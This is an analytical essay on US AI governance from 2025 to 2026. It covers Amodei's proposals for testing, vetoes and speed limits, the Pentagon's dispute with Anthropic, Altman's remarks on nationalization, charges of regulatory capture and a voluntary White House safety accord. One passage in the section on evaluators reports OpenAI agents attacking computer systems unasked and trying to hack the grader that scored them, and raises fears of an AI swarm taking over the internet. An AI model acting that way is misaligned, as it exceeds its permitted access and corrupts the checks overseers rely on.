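When the administration published its AI Action Plan that July, Anthropic welcomed the sections on infrastructure, federal use of AI, safety testing and security, and said many of them reflected its submission. It still wanted strict export controls and a transparency standard for AI developers. So the administration had agreed to much of what would help American labs build, but not to enough of the restrictions on China that the entente also requires.

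### From voluntary tests to a veto

In 2025 Anthropic also supported state laws that make labs publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, such as California's SB 53. Amodei later explained that nobody had known what form the dangers would take, so stricter laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. By June 2026 he thought the risks had arrived. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier AI could do to cybersecurity.

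He now wanted the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, whose designs it must approve before they can carry passengers. Labs whose models exceeded a compute threshold would have to let a qualified outsider test them for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of the AI
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse

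If a model's test results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorised and inspected. Labs would also have to protect their weights and report safety incidents promptly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) took its headline from the veto. The veto is the biggest change from the 2025 submission, because a lab could no longer release a model that had failed a test.

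Amodei also wanted to limit the new power to those four risks, with safeguards against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. He proposed limits on the government's own use of AI as well. Congress would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, and judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch for those used abroad. Anyone facing government action would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. He worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". If he is right, this counts against a central project as well as unregulated labs, because the officials judging whether a model was safe would work for the same government that was building it.

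The June essay also restated Amodei's proposal for a coalition, with more conditions. Members would share chips freely, deny them to outsiders, coordinate their safety rules and defend one another. They would have to renounce AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. In 2024, Amodei had asked only that they support the coalition's strategy. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so there would be no joint laboratory. The Decoder called the proposal "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The description fits the chip embargo, although Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join.

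### Evaluators and speed limits

A veto over releases does not cover models that a lab is still training or using only in-house, and by September Amodei was worried about those models. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader that scored their work. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

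Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they could check the training process as well as the finished model. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, naming the research organisation METR as an example, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. A White House accord later that autumn backed similar steps.

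The agreement between labs needs the government because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" for this reason and would require government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". That suspicion has some basis, because if every lab slows down together, the leader keeps its lead and spends less on competing. Amodei listed keeping "commercial advantage" among the merits of a coordinated approach.

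Leaders in Washington were reluctant to help. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies had a responsibility to make AI safe, and that David Sacks told the labs to go ahead and slow down without asking permission. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings were running into "political intransigence". Sacks's answer works for evaluators, whom a lab can invite in whenever it likes, but less well for a shared limit on the rate of progress, which could expose the labs to antitrust suits.

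In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait for its own new frontier models, which could grow longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The shorter wait makes sense if Anthropic fears losing ground to labs that don't wait, but it also shows that competition severely limits what a company will do alone.

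Under Amodei's proposals, private investors would still own the labs and pay for their compute, but the government would gain power to stop training runs and releases. In March 2025 only the company could stop either. In June 2026 Amodei offered the government a veto over releases, and by November he had extended the offer to training. That puts his plan near the strict end of the regulation Belfield sketched, in which a lab needs a regulator's approval before it starts a large run. A government with a veto but no shares would also avoid the conflict of interest in OpenAI's 5 percent proposal.

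Officials could use the veto as leverage over labs. If a lab needed approval for every major model, the government could hint that approval would come faster once the lab agreed to something else, such as military work it had refused. The limits Amodei proposed in June are meant to prevent this, but they would depend on courts willing to enforce them quickly.

### The charge of regulatory capture

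*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls Amodei's June proposals regulatory capture, whatever his motives. Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, bends regulation to serve itself rather than the public. The article compares the proposals to an approval process that drug companies design to be so expensive that no maker of cheap generics could get through it. Its first complaint is about restrictions on open-source AI. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to copy, so they cannot withdraw a model if the government reverses its release.

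In October, Sacks criticised a bill that he said Anthropic had written, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would count any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but he expected it to eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

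A rough calculation supports him. An H100 chip manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁵ operations would take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 an hour that is $14 million, which plenty of startups can raise. Congress could fix this by choosing a higher threshold and raising it as chips get cheaper, so the objection is to the number more than to the idea of testing frontier models. Sacks has since gone further. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture".

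Amodei acknowledges that arguing for regulation brings Anthropic charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, but says the company has kept doing so and has tried to put "prudence over profit". In November he added that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for its mission. Such sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but a sincere company can still write a rule that benefits it. The rules themselves are a better defence, because testing above a high threshold would apply to Anthropic and its largest rivals but not to small developers, and a veto that covers Anthropic's own models could cost it a great deal.

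Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he objects to Amodei's role. He argues that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and can be revised whenever they get in the company's way. As evidence that commerce comes first, Karpf says Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The listing went ahead on 19 November, and the Associated Press called it the biggest ever.

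Karpf's best argument is against Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. He says bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic, he argues, would sit beside people who do similar work for perhaps five times the salary, and would sooner or later apply for a job there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

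In his essays, Amodei comes closest to answering Karpf when he calls for mandatory evaluators. He asked governments to require them in the September essay that Karpf criticised, and in November he included them in his proposed law. He had also written in June that companies could not be fully trusted with AI. Karpf is therefore wrong that Amodei favours pure self-regulation, but right about the current arrangement, in which Anthropic invites the evaluators and could ask them to leave. A law could give them independent pay and real authority. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. However, the Congress that would have to pass them will change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Pacing 2.0*.

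## What Altman and Amodei have said about nationalization

Until February 2026, people discussed a government takeover of an AI lab mostly in essays. That month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for any lawful purpose, and threatened to use emergency powers if Anthropic refused. Within days, Altman took questions about nationalization on X, and Amodei explained on television why a company should be able to say no to the military.

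### The Pentagon dispute

In 2025 Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract, as did OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *Inside Anthropic* (2026), a Bloomberg programme by Emily Chang. Amodei told CBS News (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*) that Anthropic was the first company to put its models on the government's classified cloud, and that it accepted 98 or 99 percent of the uses the military wanted and refused two.

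One was mass surveillance of Americans. Private firms collect data such as people's locations and political affiliations, and the government can legally buy it. Amodei said this "was just never useful before the era of AI", because nobody could analyse so much data. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which fire without any human involvement. He thought current models were too unreliable for that, and he worried about who could say no if one person commanded ten million drones. He didn't rule such weapons out forever, and said Anthropic had offered to help prototype them in a controlled setting.

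The Pentagon told CBS that it had agreed to both limits in principle. Amodei replied that the Pentagon's draft contained escape clauses, such as "If the Pentagon deems it appropriate", and that its spokesman was still insisting on all lawful use. The wording mattered because, if buying bulk data is legal, a promise to obey the law doesn't stop the Pentagon from feeding that data to Claude.

Amodei said the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms and threatened otherwise to use the Defense Production Act or label the company a "supply chain risk". These threats are hard to reconcile, since the Act is for goods the country needs and the label is for suppliers it can't trust. Fortune's AI editor, quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, said using the Act would have been "a sort of soft nationalization of Anthropic's production pipeline". Investors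 would have kept their shares but lost the power to refuse a customer. It is unclear whether the Act would have worked, because ordering a company to serve the military first is simpler than ordering it to supply a product on terms it has never offered.

Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* that on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Hegseth said that no company with a military contract could do business with Anthropic. Amodei said the law applied only to work done under those contracts. He said that, to his knowledge, the government had never before applied the supply chain risk label to an American company, and he called the move "retaliatory and punitive".

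OpenAI then signed an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the deal relied heavily on existing law and OpenAI's technical safeguards to enforce those limits. Phillip Torrone of the electronics company Adafruit described it as a contract "with the same red lines, just worded differently". If he is right that the limits are the same, the Pentagon was objecting less to the limits than to a supplier having final say over them.

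Amodei later apologised for how he had handled the crisis but said he would still challenge the label in court (*An interview with Dario Amodei*, 2026). By June lawsuits were under way and Anthropic was barred from the Pentagon, though Chang reported that the National Security Agency was among the federal bodies eager to use Anthropic's Mythos model. In August the White House included Anthropic in talks about testing new models, and in September Amodei signed a safety accord with Trump at the White House.

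### Altman's wish, forecast and recommendation

Altman held a question session on X on Saturday 28 February, the day after Hegseth's announcement. He said afterwards that the possibility of nationalization seemed to lie behind many of the questions. His answer had four parts:

- He did not know what would happen if the government tried to nationalize OpenAI or other labs, though he had thought about it.
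- It had seemed to him "for a long time" that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".
- Nationalization "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".
- A close partnership between governments and the companies building AGI is "super important".

Only the last of these is a recommendation. The second is a vague wish, which shows that Altman is sympathetic to a government AGI project but not that he would consent to one. He did not say who would own the project, whether it would absorb the existing labs, or why it might be better. He also set no condition under which OpenAI would hand over its models. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, but Altman didn't mention this.

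Altman's forecast has held up so far for nationalization in the strict sense. The government has not taken over a lab. There have been talks about OpenAI giving it a 5 percent stake, but that is far too small for control. However, a government can get most of what it wants from a company without buying or seizing it, and his forecast does not cover that case. Just before he spoke, the Pentagon had threatened to compel a lab to supply it.

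The phrase "for a long time" is harder to check. In May 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought people would develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. A nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the researchers would be paid like start-up employees, and the project would support regulation. Although Altman named the project after a government one, he was proposing a private project that the government would regulate.

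Altman's 2026 statement could still be true, since he could have changed his mind in 2016 and truthfully said "a long time." But any private preference he had for a government project had little visible effect on what OpenAI requested. In its main policy proposals of 2024 and 2025, the company asked for power lines, permits, guarantees and voluntary testing, but never for a government project.

In the same post, Altman wrote that he was surprised how much people disagreed about whether an elected government or unelected private companies should have more power. He had no doubt that it should be the government. The principle is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle the Pentagon case, because a citizen can accept the authority of elected government and still refuse a contract with it. Congress had passed no law requiring a lab to sell AI for autonomous weapons. The demand came from one department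 in a contract negotiation.

Altman said government should have more power than companies, but that same weekend OpenAI said it could withhold an AGI from the Pentagon. During the session, a developer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. "No," she answered. "We control which models we deploy." She was talking about the present, and a future law or contract could change that.

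### Amodei's case against a takeover

Amodei had said something close to Altman's principle three months before the dispute. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI, and he favored regulation as the remedy. *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that when Anderson Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei said, "No one. Honestly, no one."

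In February he defended a decision he had made as a company leader. Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked why Americans should trust him with it instead of their government, and he gave several answers, some much better than others.

Amodei said that Anthropic is a private company and can choose what to sell, and that if the Pentagon disliked its terms, the normal response would have been to hire a competitor. This is a good argument against punishing Anthropic. But in the same interview he said officers had told him that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or longer, and a supplier's refusal is less like an ordinary business decision when the supplier is hard to replace.

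Amodei also argued that Anthropic knows better than a general what its models can do reliably. Kent pointed out that Boeing doesn't tell the military how to use its aircraft. Amodei replied that officers understand aircraft, whereas the computation that goes into AI models doubles every four months. This argument supports the limit on weapons but not the limit on surveillance, because Amodei worries that AI would do surveillance too well.

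On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law was out of date because courts and Congress had not considered what AI could do with purchased data. Anthropic would keep its own limits until they did. He conceded that this arrangement was "not tenable" in the long term and that Congress should decide. When Kent asked how Congress could catch up with something moving so fast, Amodei answered that it needed to catch up only once, because the issues were few. That was optimistic, since by June his own essay had added others, such as the right to AI advice, and new capabilities will probably raise more.

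However, he claimed only a narrow power. He told Chang that a supplier cannot approve one military operation and forbid another, and that "You basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision-makers." When she asked whether Claude had played a role in a missile strike that reportedly hit a girls' school in Iran, he stressed that a human had made the final decision but said Anthropic did not know exactly how the military had used its models. A red line in a contract may therefore achieve little when the customer's work is secret, because the company might never learn of a violation.

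Chang then asked why the government wouldn't simply take Anthropic over. Amodei called this "a very serious question" and said he shared the concerns behind it, but added, "I don't think the government should outright take us over." He thought it dangerous and unstable that private companies were building AI while the government came late, and said he would not have chosen that situation. He was scared of companies having the technology and of government having it. He wanted testing to be required before release.

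Altman and Amodei both think it is strange for private companies to be developing AGI, and both want government involved. Altman predicts that nationalization is unlikely but doesn't say whether he would oppose it. Amodei opposes it, though he makes no prediction about whether it will happen.

Amodei supported his view with some doubtful history. He told Chang that government had built or originated every previous powerful technology, naming nuclear weapons, the internet, GPS and cell phones. But private companies did much of the work on cell phones, and inventors such as the Wright brothers developed powered flight without a government programme. Government money also paid for much of the early research on AI, so AI is less purely private than he suggested. His argument doesn't depend on this history, only on the claim that AI gives whoever controls it too much power.

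He made that claim about both sides in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writing that a government could use a drone army that obeys unlawful orders and that a company could become something like a state, as the East India Company did. Amodei therefore wants checks both inside and outside the labs, and gives Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, as an example. In September he gave an interview to *Sunday Morning*, which CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) introduced with his words "We need to slow down." Bolt's *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (2026) reports that he was still uncomfortable with private companies building AI and preferred joint governance to sole government control. The laws he has proposed suggest what joint governance could mean. Labs would stay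 private, but his June plan would let government block a dangerous release, and the law he outlined in November would also let it block risky training.

The Pentagon dispute is an early test of the idea that company and state should check each other. Anthropic could refuse, and the government could not make it agree within three days. But the Pentagon had another supplier almost immediately. One lab's refusal protects the public only if the other labs refuse too. Recognizing this, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed the letter "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their employers to reject the same two uses.

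A single government project would remove even that weak check. Torrone compared Anthropic to the Manhattan Project scientists who tried to set conditions on the bomb. Amodei told Chang that, of the people in that history, he identified most with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan before publishing the surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them, but the government already had the weapon and did not need his permission.

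### Do the labs' warnings invite nationalization?

David Sacks argues that the labs bring talk of nationalization on themselves. If their leaders keep saying that AI could kill millions of people or overturn the economy, he says, they shouldn't be surprised when politicians conclude that no private company should have it. He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Around the time of the Pentagon dispute, Palantir's chief executive made a cruder version of the argument, saying that if Silicon Valley expects to take everyone's white-collar job and also refuses to help the military, it should expect nationalization.

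Several of Amodei's own statements support this objection. He has compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He told Chang that companies given early access to Mythos had called it a "super weapon". In his June essay, he concedes that the most powerful AI may soon look less like aeroplanes and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials". Fortune (2026) reported that investor Gavin Baker, speaking in August on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Baker's account is hearsay, and Amodei responded to his comments with a long post defending how Anthropic talks about risk and regulation.

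Altman has some sympathy with Sacks here. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, he criticised "doomerism" that people use to gain power or control or to enforce a worldview. He also criticised blind optimism.

A danger can justify public control over what a company does without justifying public ownership of the company. Airlines and drug makers can kill large numbers of people, and the United States regulates them instead of seizing them. Amodei told Chang something similar. He said that some people in Silicon Valley had fought even transparency rules as a threat to innovation, then talked of nationalization as soon as they saw the first real danger. He said they had swung from one extreme, opposing regulation, to something "completely communist".

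Keeping quiet about the risks would also be a poor way for a lab to avoid nationalization. If a model caused a disaster and the public learned that the lab had known of the risk and hidden it, demand for a takeover would be much stronger. And if the warnings are true, protecting Anthropic's independence is no reason to withhold them. Amodei wrote in June that he has a duty to be open about the risks, and that public concern in response is democratic accountability working as it should.

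Sacks's objection gets stronger if AI comes to resemble nuclear material. In 1946 Congress made the federal government the sole owner of American nuclear fuel. It let private companies run reactors from 1954, but did not let them own the fuel until 1964. So the state can own the most dangerous part of an industry and license the rest. For AI, that part might be the weights of the strongest models. Amodei says more aggressive measures may be needed at that stage, but he hasn't said whether they would include public ownership.

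### The partnership that exists

Altman's "close partnership" so far consists mainly of voluntary commitments. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" to protect information systems and develop AI, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). The administration then wrote a framework for reviewing models before their release. White House officials went through it with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to Goryachev's *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026). The framework lets a lab give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before its public release. It also covers confidentiality, insider threats and protection of the companies' intellectual property.

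OpenAI submitted Astra for review, the first model it had rated "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Altman told Axios the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it." He called it productive and said such work would matter more as models improved. His "of course" may reflect real agreement, but OpenAI also had a practical reason not to refuse, because it had seen the government blacklist Anthropic.

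The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders can't see which results would worry the reviewers or what the government would do about them. Companies outside the process also don't know what may be expected of them. Altman said that after he first testified to Congress in 2023, he expected it to pass a basic framework for advanced AI, and it still hasn't.

The broader agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's signature came from its president, Greg Brockman; Altman gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers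 of control that the companies accepted:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
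4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Three of the four layers are internal to the company. The outside auditor is the main addition to what a careful lab might do anyway, but the accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a training run or a release. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Kanchwala (2026) notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

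Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The accord provides no penalty if a company dismisses its auditor. In February his administration had threatened to compel a lab to supply the military on the Pentagon's terms, but in September it asked the same lab only for a promise to keep its models safe. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.
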